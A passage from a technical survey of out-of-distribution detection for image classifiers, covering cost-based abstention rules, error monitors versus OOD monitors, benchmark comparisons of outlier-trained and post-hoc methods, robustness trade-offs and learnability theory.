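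r(x) + b · q/(1 − q) > c

By Bayes' rule, q/(1 − q) equals π/(1 − π) times the density ratio g(x) = p(x | o)/p(x | i), which measures how much more common x is among OOD inputs than among ID inputs. Here o refers to the OOD inputs in deployment, not to the training outliers. The rule becomes

r(x) + b · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > c

The rule reduces to Chow's rule if π is zero, and to a pure OOD detector if r(x) is removed. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive the same rule with π absorbed into the costs. Both papers also show that OOD inputs affect only whether the system should answer. When it answers, it should choose the same class as if all inputs were ID.

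As an example, let c be 0.3, b be 10 and π be 1%. The density ratio is then multiplied by 10/99, or 0.101. The table compares the full rule with versions that leave out one of its two terms:

| Input | r(x) | g(x) | Sum | Confidence alone | Density ratio alone | Full rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant vehicle, either a bus or a truck | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.46 | Abstain | Predict | Abstain |
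| Helicopter | 0.064 | 20 | 2.08 | Predict | Abstain | Abstain |
| Car with an unusual load | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 | Predict | Predict | Abstain |

A pure OOD detector accepts the distant vehicle because it is familiar, although the classifier is almost as likely to be wrong as right. A rule based only on confidence accepts the helicopter because the classifier assigns "car" a softmax probability of 0.936. The car with an unusual load passes both tests, but its two moderate risks together exceed the penalty for abstaining.

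Whether to abstain depends on the OOD share, π, as well as the costs. At π = 1%, only 17% of inputs with the helicopter's density ratio are OOD, and the system should abstain on them only because a mistake has such a high cost. If π falls to 0.1%, the three sums become 0.45, 0.26 and 0.22, so the system should abstain only on the distant vehicle. A threshold set to accept 95% of ID inputs does not change with π or the costs.

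The rule is simpler if a prediction on an OOD input has a loss of 1, like any other error, and abstaining has a loss of c on every input. A prediction is right with probability p(i | x) · M(x), so the system should abstain when this product is below 1 − c. The product equals the score s2 from the comparison of joint objectives, provided that p(i | x) reflects the actual OOD inputs and their actual proportion.

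The harms of different errors are often hard to state in common units, so Franc and colleagues also consider a developer who sets limits on the shares of ID inputs rejected and OOD inputs accepted. The best score still has the form r(x) + μ·g(x), and the limits determine the weight μ. In an example with synthetic data, they required the system to accept at least 70% of ID inputs and at most 20% of OOD inputs. The combined score had an error rate of 13.3% on the accepted ID inputs. Of three methods with a fixed single score, two had error rates of 14.3% and 15.7%, and the third could not meet both limits. AUROC ranked these three methods in the opposite order to the open-set classification rate, which also takes accuracy into account.

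### Estimating the density ratio

Softmax confidence can't replace the density ratio, because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes. Suppose an input has a 27% chance of being a car, 2% a bus, 1% a truck and 70% something unknown. A perfect three-class classifier rescales the first three numbers to 90%, 6.7% and 3.3%. It gives the same output for an input that is certainly one of the three classes, with those rescaled probabilities. Narasimhan and colleagues prove that in some cases every threshold on the maximum softmax probability leads to wrong decisions.

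Wild data can supply the missing information if they have the same OOD share as the deployment. Let w be how much more common an input is in the wild data than in the ID data. From the mixture formula, w = (1 − π) + π·g(x), so the second term of the rule is

b · (w/(1 − π) − 1)

For the helicopter, w is 1.19, and the term is 10 × (1.19/0.99 − 1) = 2.02. An error of 0.05 in w changes this term by about 0.5, which is more than the penalty for abstaining. The rule therefore needs a very accurate estimate of w when OOD inputs are rare and mistakes on them are heavily penalised.

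The combined rule can work well when the estimate is good. Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, tested it on an ImageNet classifier with five OOD collections. They averaged the error rate on accepted ID inputs with the share of OOD inputs accepted, and summarised the result over all acceptance rates. The resulting risk was 9.4% to 17.5% with confidence alone, 12.7% to 16.7% with the estimated density ratio alone, and 4.2% to 7.4% with both. However, half of the wild data used for the estimate was OOD and came from the same collections as the OOD test images.

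Without such data, the rule can do worse than confidence alone, because it is optimal only if its inputs are accurate. Narasimhan and colleagues combined softmax confidence with existing OOD scores computed from ID data, treating those scores as density ratios. On ImageNet, the rule with a score based on the magnitude of the features had a higher risk than the maximum softmax probability on all eight OOD collections. With a score based on the part of the features that the main directions of the ID data don't explain, it did better on five collections and worse on three.

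### Most alarms are false when OOD inputs are rare

In the earlier example, where 1% of 10,000 inputs were OOD, only about 9% of alarms were correct at an FPR95 of 50%. Lowering the FPR95 to 20% raises the number of correct alarms from 50 to 80 but leaves the 495 false alarms unchanged, so only about 14% of alarms are correct.

Lowering the FPR95 further would not help much while the threshold still rejects 5% of ID inputs. Even with an FPR95 of zero, only 17% of alarms would be correct. With an FPR95 of 20%, half of alarms would be correct only if about 6% of inputs were OOD.

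A detector can be worth using even if most of its alarms are false. With b = 10 and c = 0.3, the 80 correct alarms reduce the total loss by 800 and the 495 false ones add about 149, ignoring any classification errors they prevent. If b is 1, the correct alarms reduce the loss by only 80, so the detector increases it overall. It breaks even when b is about 1.9. The calculation assumes that whoever receives the flagged inputs still examines them carefully after many false alarms.

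### Uncertainty and distance are different from being OOD

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that most detectors don't estimate whether an input comes from another distribution. Scores based on logits measure how uncertain the classifier is among its own classes. Scores based on features measure how far an input is from the training data in a space the network learned for a different purpose. An ID input can be ambiguous or have unusual features, while an OOD input can be classified confidently and have typical features.

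In the simplest example, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks reached 95% accuracy. The task did not require it to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs, and its features for the two largely overlapped. A score based on distance to the class centres had an AUROC of 53.7% on dogs, barely better than guessing.

Larger networks reduce this overlap but do not remove it. To measure it, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the features of ImageNet images and of the OOD images it had to detect. Even with features from a very large model pre-trained on internet-scale data, its AUROC on a difficult set of OOD images was more than five percentage points below perfect. They call the remaining error irreducible, but a nonlinear classifier might separate the same features better.

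Existing detectors also lack a way to choose which features to use. When Li and colleagues used the OOD data to select the most informative directions in feature space, the AUROC of the distance score rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the best directions for one OOD collection made detection worse on others.

Uncertainty can also fail to distinguish OOD inputs from ID ones. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects that have their own classes, so a classifier has good reason to be unsure which label to give. Logit-based scores separated these ID photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%.

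According to Li and colleagues, measuring model uncertainty does not solve the problem either. With unlimited ID data, a Bayesian model would have no uncertainty left about its weights, even though OOD inputs would still exist. They saw this effect in a linear layer on fixed features, where detection got worse as the training set grew. The argument is less conclusive for flexible networks, because different networks can fit unlimited ID data equally well and still give different predictions on other inputs.

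The density of the ID data is also not enough to determine whether an input is more likely to be ID or OOD. Suppose ID inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD inputs one with mean 2, both with standard deviation 1. The values −2 and 2 have the same ID density, so a density model gives them the same score. But the ratio of OOD density to ID density is exp(2x − 2), which is 7.4 at x = 2 and only 0.002 at x = −2. An input of −2 is rare, but it is almost certainly ID unless OOD inputs are extremely common.

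Li and colleagues conclude that detectors should estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. Training with outliers does this only for OOD inputs that resemble the training outliers. For example, they trained a network with two known classes, keyboards and porcupines, and a third class for everything else, using cups and skyscrapers as the examples of the third class. It recognised bottles and cans as OOD but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines than like cups.

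One reply is that uncertainty is worth detecting even when it has nothing to do with whether an input is OOD. Flagging an ambiguous ID photograph counts as a mistake in an OOD benchmark, but Chow's rule may reject the same photograph. Narasimhan and colleagues point out that standard detectors tend to reject misclassified ID inputs, so evaluating them only on OOD detection can underestimate their usefulness. This reply doesn't help with the dogs, because the network's features make these OOD inputs look like ordinary cats.

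### Detecting the model's errors instead

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a safety monitor should detect the model's errors, whatever their cause. They call the inputs that a model handles correctly its scope, and the task of detecting inputs outside it out-of-model-scope detection. Unlike "OOD", this target is clearly defined for any labelled test set.

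Brightening CIFAR-10 images shows how rejecting OOD inputs differs from rejecting errors. As the brightness factor rose from 1 to 2, 3 and 4, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. It is unclear when the images become OOD. A monitor that rejects all images at factor 2 discards about four correct predictions for every error it prevents.

Guérin and colleagues also simulated a perfect OOD detector using the true ID and OOD labels. In the median of 18 tests with new classes, it caught fewer than 93% of the network's errors, because it accepted every misclassified ID image. It caught a smaller share when the OOD inputs came from familiar classes under covariate shift or adversarial attack.

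The gap can be much larger when OOD inputs are rare. Suppose the classifier in the base-rate example gets 4% of ID inputs wrong. Its 10,000 inputs then include 396 ID errors and 100 OOD inputs. A perfect OOD detector catches every OOD input but none of the ID errors, so it catches only 20% of the 496 errors.

Which monitor looks best depends on whether the target is the network's errors or OOD inputs. When Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, the one with clearly the highest recall for errors did not have the highest recall for OOD inputs. They also found that monitors that learn what normal inputs look like should be trained without the images that the network misclassifies. Leaving these out raised one monitor's average recall for errors from 75% to 77%, while its average precision remained at 68%.

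For semantic shift, the two targets can be reconciled by weighing how harmful each kind of error is. If all errors are equally harmful, the best score is the probability that the prediction is right, as Guérin and colleagues would want. If a prediction on an OOD input is more harmful than an ordinary mistake, the system also needs to distinguish the two kinds of error. Guérin and colleagues accept that tests of error monitors should include OOD inputs, and note that few do.

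Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), including Guérin, treat OOD and error monitors as complementary in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They reserve the term "OOD monitor" for methods that examine only the input data. They count scores computed from a model's features or outputs, including the maximum softmax probability and the energy, as error monitors.

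They tested three monitors on a network that locates runways in images from a landing aircraft:

- One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the intended operating conditions.
- An OOD monitor checked four simple image properties, such as brightness and the amount of edges.
- An error monitor checked whether the network's outputs fell within the ranges seen for correct detections.

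The network made an error on 20.2% of the test images. The OOD and error monitors each caught about a fifth of these errors, but the OOD monitor wrongly rejected 15.0% of all images and the error monitor only 6.6%. Together, the three monitors caught 48% of the errors and wrongly rejected 31.1% of all images. Dario and colleagues consider this false-alarm rate too high for a safety-critical system.

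The comparison reversed on corrupted images. With moderate random noise, the network failed on 60% of images. The error monitor caught only 6% of these failures, probably because the noise also disturbed the outputs the monitor relied on. The OOD monitor caught all of them, but only because it rejected every image, including the 40% that the network had handled correctly.

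## What joint training gains and costs in measured comparisons

A developer with a trained classifier can add a post-hoc score in a few lines of code. Joint training is worth the extra work only if it detects OOD inputs better than a post-hoc score does, without making the classifier much less accurate. Most of the results so far come from papers that proposed one of the methods they tested. A benchmark that runs many methods on the same networks and test sets allows a more neutral comparison.

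### Outlier Exposure on a common benchmark

For OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues compared about 40 methods. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200 they trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, three times for each method. Where a method needed outliers, they used ImageNet pictures from classes that appear in neither the ID data nor the OOD test sets. Each cell below gives the near-OOD AUROC, the far-OOD AUROC and the ID accuracy, in per cent:

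| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 / 90.7 / 95.1 | 80.3 / 77.8 / 77.3 | 83.3 / 90.1 / 86.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 / 91.2 / 95.1 | 80.9 / 79.8 / 77.3 | 82.5 / 90.9 / 86.4 |
| VOS | 87.7 / 90.8 / 94.3 | 80.9 / 81.3 / 77.2 | 82.5 / 91.0 / 86.2 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8 / 96.0 / 94.6 | 88.3 / 81.4 / 76.8 | 84.8 / 89.0 / 85.8 |

The first two rows use the same ordinary classifier. Compared with that classifier's maximum softmax probability, Outlier Exposure raised near-OOD AUROC by 7 points on CIFAR-10, 8 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on ImageNet-200. It lowered accuracy by about half a point on each dataset. It helped less on far-OOD data, where it was a point worse than the ordinary classifier on ImageNet-200. VOS, which uses artificial outliers, performed almost the same as the energy score.

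Post-hoc scores can also do much better than the two in the table, but the best one depends on the dataset. ASH, which prunes activations, had a far-OOD AUROC of 93.9% on ImageNet-200, five points above Outlier Exposure, but only 78.5% on CIFAR-10. The nearest-neighbour distance did well on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 90.6% on near-OOD data and 93.0% on far-OOD data.

Methods that changed the training without using outliers achieved much of the same gain on CIFAR-10. Logit normalisation, Wei and colleagues' loss that holds the magnitude of the logits constant, had AUROCs of 92.3% on near OOD data and 96.7% on far OOD data. RotPred, which adds the task of predicting an image's rotation, reached 92.7% on near OOD data with an accuracy of 95.4%. Training on outliers doesn't guarantee an improvement. UDG, which also trains on them, had AUROCs of 74.3% and 82.1% on ImageNet-200, and its accuracy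 fell to 68.1%.

The benchmark has no outlier-trained results for the full ImageNet, because Zhang and colleagues found it hard to collect outliers that did not overlap with the test data. The best results on this dataset came from post-hoc scores on ordinary classifiers. AugMix, which trains on randomly distorted and blended versions of each image, improved them further, raising ASH's near-OOD AUROC from 78.2% to 82.2% and accuracy from 76.2% to 77.6%.

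The evidence therefore supports joint training for small images and near-OOD data, but only weakly for large images. Even the good results on CIFAR are less conclusive because the training outliers came from ImageNet, as did Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training outliers help mainly when they resemble the test data.

### Studies that change only the ID training

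*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tests 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50 networks. All the networks were trained on ImageNet, but with different augmentations, pre-training or schedules, and some with adversarial training. None had a detection term in its objective, so the study doesn't measure the effect of joint training.

Across these networks, average AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard recipe (a rank correlation of 0.38), and fell slightly above that (−0.08). This only partly supports the assumption, which researchers often make, that a more accurate classifier detects OOD inputs better. Krumpl and colleagues report the decline as highly significant, but they presumably count every combination of network, detector and test set as a separate observation. If each of the 56 networks counted only once, such a weak correlation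 would be indistinguishable from zero.

The pairing of network and detector explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, far more than either did alone. ReAct, ASH and SCALE, which modify the network's activations, were at or near their best on the standard ResNet-50. They did worse on many networks trained with newer recipes, which change the activations these detectors rely on. Whether joint training beats post-hoc detection therefore depends on the ordinary classifier's training recipe.

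The study also shows one way lower classification accuracy can worsen OOD detection. The maximum softmax probability separated correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an AUROC of 90.7%, but for misclassified ID images the AUROC was only 67.7%. For GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers, both figures were 89.7%. If joint training causes more classification errors, the maximum softmax probability may lose some of the improvement in detection it gained from the outliers.

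Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, did change the loss, but all four of their losses use only ID images. Besides cross-entropy they tested:

- a prototype loss, which draws images towards a learned centre for their class
- a triplet loss, which places an image closer to one from its own class than to one from another class
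- an average-precision loss, which ranks the images of a class above all others

They used ResNet-18 and the same test sets as OpenOOD v1.5. The cells again give near AUROC, far AUROC and ID accuracy:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 88.2 / 91.0 / 95.0 | 80.9 / 80.5 / 77.1 | 83.5 / 91.2 / 86.7 |
| Prototype | 87.9 / 91.3 / 95.1 | 80.0 / 79.9 / 78.2 | 80.8 / 89.7 / 86.1 |
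| Triplet | 88.9 / 92.3 / 93.6 | 77.0 / 80.5 / 69.0 | 74.4 / 84.7 / 68.1 |
| Average precision | 88.8 / 92.3 / 94.9 | 79.3 / 77.7 / 77.2 | 82.5 / 90.5 / 86.7 |

Training with cross-entropy gave the most consistent OOD detection. The triplet loss gave slightly better results on CIFAR-10 but much worse ones when there were more classes. Genç and colleagues scored the triplet network by nearest-neighbour distance and the others by their softmax outputs, so the scoring methods may explain some of the differences.

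Neither study is evidence against joint training. If anything, the second makes the benefit of outliers on CIFAR-10 look larger, because switching ID losses changed near-OOD AUROC by at most one point, while Outlier Exposure improved it by seven points in OpenOOD v1.5.

Developers who stay with post-hoc detection may be able to choose a detector without any OOD data. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) used eight geometric properties of a trained network's features, such as how tightly each class clusters, to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors. They fitted the predictor on one architecture, VGG-13, and applied it to ResNet-18. The best detector on the shortlist closed 55–80% of the gap between the strongest single fixed choice and the best available detector. This measure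 is somewhat generous because a developer still has to pick one detector from the shortlist.

### What distorts the comparisons

Outliers used in training can make a test too easy even if they share no images with the test set. In the first version of OpenOOD, some classes appeared in both the training outliers and the test set, which turned detection into ordinary classification of known classes. Version 1.5 keeps the classes separate, but images from the same source can still share a style, resolution and framing.

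The opposite problem arises when an OOD test set contains ID images. Besides the Tiny ImageNet images mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,305 images from the scene dataset Places365 because they showed CIFAR classes. Suppose 5% of an OOD test set belongs to known classes. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, a perfect detector would also accept 95% of these, so its measured FPR95 would be 4.75% and its AUROC 97.5%. A detector could beat these figures only by wrongly rejecting ID images like the ones in the test set, so small differences between the top methods mean little on such data.

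Contamination is harder to avoid with ImageNet, because one photograph can show several of its 1,000 classes. The near-OOD tests in OpenOOD v1.5 include NINCO, a collection of 5,879 images selected by hand to exclude ImageNet classes.

Image processing can also make OOD images easier to detect. The benchmark excludes the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet that many earlier papers used, because resizing left visible artefacts. A network can detect those artefacts without learning anything about unfamiliar objects.

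In several earlier papers, hyperparameters were chosen on the test data. OpenOOD v1.5 provides separate validation images with different classes, but they are not entirely independent of the test data. For CIFAR, the OOD validation images are 1,000 pictures from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes, and the rest of Tiny ImageNet is a test set. Tuning can therefore still favour methods that suit Tiny ImageNet.

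### Pretrained vision-language models

CLIP, the model pre-trained to match images with captions, can classify images without further training. A developer writes a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" for each class, and CLIP measures how similar the image is to each phrase. Maximum concept matching (MCM) applies a softmax to these similarities and uses the largest value as its score. MCM is a zero-shot detection method because it needs no labelled images from the developer.

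In OpenOOD v1.5, zero-shot CLIP was much better on far OOD data than an ImageNet classifier with the same architecture, but the results on near OOD data were mixed. DINOv2, which is trained on images without labels or captions, did better than the ImageNet classifier on both near and far OOD data after a linear classification layer was added. These comparisons aren't fully controlled, since CLIP and DINOv2 were trained on far more images than the ImageNet classifier.

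A few labelled images per class can adapt CLIP further. LoCoOp keeps CLIP fixed and learns the wording of the phrases as vectors instead of words. Its loss is a joint objective with uniform targets for outliers. The outliers are patches of the training images that do not resemble the labelled class, mostly background.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found that this tuning helped on the usual test sets and hurt on harder ones. Their own method, GOOD, adds a penalty for moving away from the outputs of zero-shot CLIP. If u is zero-shot CLIP's confidence in an image, the loss is

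(1 − u) · L_train + λ · u · L_reg

L_train is LoCoOp's joint loss, and L_reg is the average absolute difference between the outputs of the tuned and original models. The penalty is therefore strongest where CLIP was already confident. The FPR95s, in per cent, were:

| Test | Zero-shot MCM | LoCoOp | GOOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet against four usual collections, one labelled image per class | 44.5 | 40.5 | 38.3 |
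| ImageNet against OpenImage-O | 41.4 | 45.1 | 41.4 |
| ImageNet against NINCO | 79.2 | 82.5 | 79.2 |
| ImageNet against SSB-hard | 88.8 | 90.3 | 88.8 |
| ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20 | 5.6 | 28.2 | 5.7 |
| ImageNet-20 against ImageNet-10 | 11.9 | 34.4 | 16.1 |

ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 are small sets of similar but different classes. LoCoOp's large losses there suggest that it learned to recognise the background of its few training images rather than unfamiliar objects. GOOD avoided most of these losses, but did no better than untuned CLIP on the three harder ImageNet tests. It also had the lowest accuracy with 16 images per class, at 70.3%, compared with 71.4% for LoCoOp and 72.1% for similar tuning without a detection term.

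No method in the table is close to reliable on NINCO or SSB-hard. CLIP's FPR95 is 79% or more on both, so it accepts most of their unfamiliar images.

### The cost on noisy images of known classes

In the usual tests, all the ID images are clean. Zhang and colleagues also ran "full-spectrum" tests, in which the ID images include corrupted photographs, drawings and newly collected pictures of the ImageNet classes. A good detector should accept all of these. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than ten points, and that of the maximum softmax probability fell from 76.0% to 60.8%.

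Those are errors of the detector. Joint training can also make the classifier worse at labelling noisy images, as Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, with a shrunken copy of ImageNet as the outliers in every row but the first, and tested them on clean images and on images with random noise. The results, in per cent, were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy | FPR95 |
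|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier, maximum softmax probability | 96.1 | 87.4 | 42.0 |
| Uniform targets | 96.0 | 72.6 | 6.6 |
| Energy loss | 96.1 | 79.0 | 3.6 |
| Prior Network | 95.7 | 85.5 | 4.3 |
| WOODS | 96.0 | 80.1 | 7.1 |
| SCONE | 96.0 | 78.8 | 7.0 |
| Decoupled uncertainty learning | 96.0 | 88.0 | 5.9 |

With uniform targets, accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points on noisy images but hardly changed on clean ones, so a developer who checked only the clean test set would not notice the drop.

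The amount of accuracy lost depends on the type of corruption. With uniform targets, the average error rate across 15 types rose from 23.6% to 32.4%. For glass blur, which scrambles nearby pixels, it rose from 42.4% to 82.0%. For brighter images it rose only from 5.1% to 5.8%, and for lower contrast it fell by one percentage point.

The choice of outliers also affects accuracy. The shrunken ImageNet covers all 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog, so it trains the network to be unsure about some things that CIFAR-10 has classes for. OpenOOD's outliers for CIFAR leave such classes out, and training with uniform targets on them gave 80.5% accuracy on noisy images, compared with 72.6% with the shrunken ImageNet. But the overlap can't be the whole explanation, because on CIFAR-100 accuracy fell by about ten points with either collection.

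Low-level traces in the outlier images may also contribute. With OpenOOD's outliers, the error rate on JPEG-compressed images rose from 18.6% to 41.3%, possibly because the network had learned to associate compression artefacts with outliers. With the shrunken ImageNet, the error rate was only 21.4%.

On ImageNet-200, uniform targets left noisy accuracy at 74.8%, the same as for the ordinary classifier, but their benefit nearly disappeared. Their FPR95 was 53.6%, compared with 51.6% for the ordinary classifier scored by its largest logit.

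A smaller λ avoids part of the cost. In a separate series of runs on CIFAR-10, Zhang, Feng and colleagues varied the weight on the uniform targets:

| λ | Error on noisy images (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6 | 35.2 |
| 0.0005 | 13.6 | 8.4 |
| 0.005 | 15.5 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 18.5 | 5.6 |

The smallest weight λ produced nearly all of the improvement in detection and less than half of the total loss in accuracy. Increasing λ a thousandfold from there lowered the FPR95 by less than three points and raised the error rate by five points.

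### A lower bound on the error

Zhang, Feng and colleagues call this conflict the sensitive-robust dilemma and support it with a lower bound on the classification loss. Let P_cov be the distribution of noisy images of known classes, and P_sem that of images from new classes. For K classes,

E_cov[−log p(y | x)] ≥ C − √2 · E_sem[√(L_out(x) − log K)] − 2d

L_out is the cross-entropy against uniform targets. It is never below log K, so training the detector well shrinks the middle term towards zero and raises the bound. The constant C doesn't depend on the trained network. The last term, d, measures how differently networks in the chosen family can behave on the two kinds of image:

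d = sup over f, f′ in F of ( E_cov[TV(f, f′)] − E_sem[TV(f, f′)] )

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two lists of class probabilities. If d is small, two networks that agree on images of new classes must also nearly agree on noisy images of known classes.

The proof has three steps:

1. A low detection loss means that predictions on new classes are close to uniform.
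2. If d is small, predictions on noisy images must then be close to uniform as well.
3. A nearly uniform prediction gives the correct class a low probability, so the classification loss is high.

The lower bound on the loss for noisy images depends heavily on d. With ten classes and unambiguous labels, C is 0.8. If d is 0 and the detection loss is as low as possible, the loss on noisy images must be at least 0.8. If d is above 0.4, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative, because cross-entropy is never negative.

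Suppose that some network in the family classifies every noisy image correctly with certainty and gives uniform predictions on every new class. The total variation distance between its output and that of a network that always predicts uniformly is 0.9 on the noisy images and 0 on the new classes, so d is at least 0.9. The bound can therefore establish a conflict only when no network in the family could do both tasks perfectly. Zhang, Feng and colleagues justify a small d by arguing that some images of new classes closely resemble known ones. That is plausible for the hardest near-OOD images but much less so for house numbers or textures.

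The bound also applies to the loss, not accuracy. A network that assigns 19% probability to the correct class and 9% to each of the other nine has a loss of 1.66 but still classifies the image correctly. The theorem explains how uncertainty can spread from outliers to similar ID images, but the evidence for the 15-point drop is experimental.

The energy loss doesn't require uniform predictions, but gradient descent can produce them anyway. The loss's slope with respect to each logit is proportional to that class's softmax probability, so gradient descent lowers the largest logit most. For the helicopter with logits of 5, 2 and 1, the slope for "car" is about 20 times the slope for "bus". After training with the shrunken ImageNet, the average entropy of predictions on noisy CIFAR-10 images rose from 0.11 to 1.05. With OpenOOD's outliers it rose only to 0.14, yet accuracy still fell by almost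 four points, so flatter predictions are probably not the only cause of the lost accuracy.

### SCONE

Bai, Canal and colleagues (2023), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, approach the conflict through wild data. They add a third component to the mixture, for known classes under covariate shift:

P_wild = (1 − π_c − π_s) · P_in + π_c · P_cov + π_s · P_sem

WOODS flags an input if its energy is above zero, and it is trained to flag as many wild inputs as possible. When those include cars in the snow, training pushes its boundary close to the clean ID data in order to flag them too. SCONE adds a margin by requiring nearly all labelled ID inputs to have an energy below a negative number η instead of below zero. WOODS is the special case η = 0.

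The margin helps because a very low energy requires a large logit. For a correctly classified image the large logit is that of the right class, and a similar image should inherit some of it. Bai and colleagues analyse this for two classes with logits f/2 and −f/2. They assume that every shifted image has features within a distance δ of an ID image of the same class, and that f changes by at most L per unit of distance. The shifted image then keeps the correct label if

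η ≤ −log(exp(Lδ/2) + exp(−Lδ/2))

For Lδ = 2, an energy margin of −1.13 is enough. But this simplified classifier could never flag anything, because its energy is always below −0.69. The argument explains the gain in accuracy but not how SCONE combines that gain with detection.

In a test with handwritten digits, 30% of the wild data were corrupted digits and 40% were pictures of clothing. WOODS classified 88.1% of the corrupted digits correctly and SCONE classified 96.5%, and both methods had an FPR95 below 0.2%. On CIFAR-10 under covariate shift, SCONE raised accuracy from 52.8% to 84.7%.

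The improvement seems to depend on having the right shift in the wild data. When Zhang, Feng and colleagues trained SCONE without noisy images, it did slightly worse than WOODS on noisy CIFAR-10 images. SCONE was designed to use such images in training, but many developers would also lack them, because they can't know every kind of noise in advance.

### Decoupled uncertainty learning

Zhang, Feng and colleagues propose decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL), which needs outliers but no noisy images. Like a Prior Network, it outputs a Dirichlet distribution, so the detector can use the distribution's width while the classifier uses its average.

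DUL fine-tunes a trained classifier with the loss

E_ID[−log p(y | x)] + E_OOD[λ · max(0, h₀ + m − h) + γ · KL(p ‖ p₀)]

Here h is the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, p is the average prediction, and the subscript 0 marks their values before fine-tuning. The λ term widens the distribution for each outlier until h has risen by the margin m. The γ term keeps the average prediction where it was, so the network can still classify the helicopter as probably a car while flagging it as unfamiliar. If the parameters are the exponentials of the logits, widening the distribution without changing the average prediction means lowering all the logits equally, which the energy loss allows but does not require.

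On CIFAR-10, DUL's accuracy on noisy images was 88.0%, slightly above the ordinary classifier's, and its FPR95 was 5.9%. Its average error over the 15 kinds of corruption was 23.7%, compared with 23.6% for the ordinary classifier. On CIFAR-100, noisy accuracy stayed at about 56% while the FPR95 fell from 74.6% to 12.5%. On ImageNet-200, DUL had the lowest FPR95 in the comparison, 49.1%, but this was only 2.5 points lower than the FPR95 from using an ordinary classifier's largest logit.

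The γ term seems to account for most of the improvement in noisy accuracy. Adding it to the energy loss raised noisy accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 79.0% to 87.5%, although the FPR95 rose from 3.6% to 6.2% and clean accuracy fell by almost a percentage point. With uniform targets, it restored noisy accuracy to 87.4% but raised the FPR95 to 29.6%, because the uniform-target term favours flat predictions and the γ term penalises them.

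The averages somewhat overstate the performance of all the outlier-trained methods. In one CIFAR-10 run, DUL's FPR95 was 15.6% on Places365 but 0% on the resized LSUN images, which OpenOOD v1.5 excludes because of their artefacts.

DUL also leaves the full-spectrum problem partly unsolved. Its accuracy figures count every noisy image, including those its detector would flag. As Zhang, Feng and colleagues added more noise to CIFAR-10 images, DUL's average predictions stayed fairly confident, but its differential entropy rose from −21.2 to −14.6. Higher values indicate less familiar inputs, so a system that abstains when differential entropy is high could reject many noisy images that DUL classifies correctly.

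## When detection can be learned at all

Benchmarks test detectors on particular collections of OOD inputs, so even excellent results don't establish how well a detector would do on other collections. Learning theorists ask more generally whether there is an algorithm that sees only ID data and is guaranteed to approach the lowest possible joint risk as the amount of data grows. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) address this question in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, using the theory of PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which also includes the sample-size theorem of Blumer and colleagues.

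They call the combination of an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and an OOD share π a domain. A rule h assigns each input to one of the K classes or flags it, and its risk is

R_π(h) = (1 − π) · R_in(h) + π · R_out(h)

R_in is the average loss on ID inputs, whether h gives them the wrong class or flags them. R_out is the average loss on OOD inputs, which arises when h accepts them. The algorithm chooses a rule from a family H. It knows which domains are possible but not which one it faces. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm A, given a set S of n labelled ID examples, satisfies

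E[R_π(A(S))] − min over h in H of R_π(h) ≤ ε(n)

for every possible domain, where ε(n) is a single sequence that falls to zero as n grows.

ID examples carry no information about π, so Fang and colleagues mostly assume that it could have any value. The chosen rule must then be nearly the best when π is close to 0 and only R_in matters, and also when π is close to 1 and only R_out matters. This is possible only if one rule can nearly minimise both, which means that

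min R_π = (1 − π) · min R_in + π · min R_out, for every π

Fang and colleagues call this the linear condition. If only one pair of distributions is possible, the condition is sufficient as well as necessary, because the algorithm can output the right rule without using the data.

### Why overlap breaks the condition

Suppose there is one known class, and a region of the input space holds 20% of the ID inputs and 30% of the OOD inputs, distributed identically within it. Outside the region, ID and OOD inputs do not overlap. Accepting everything makes R_in zero, and flagging everything makes R_out zero, so the right-hand side of the linear condition is zero. But at π = 0.5, accepting all inputs in the region gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and flagging them all gives a risk of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. Every rule therefore has a risk of at least 0.10, so the condition fails.

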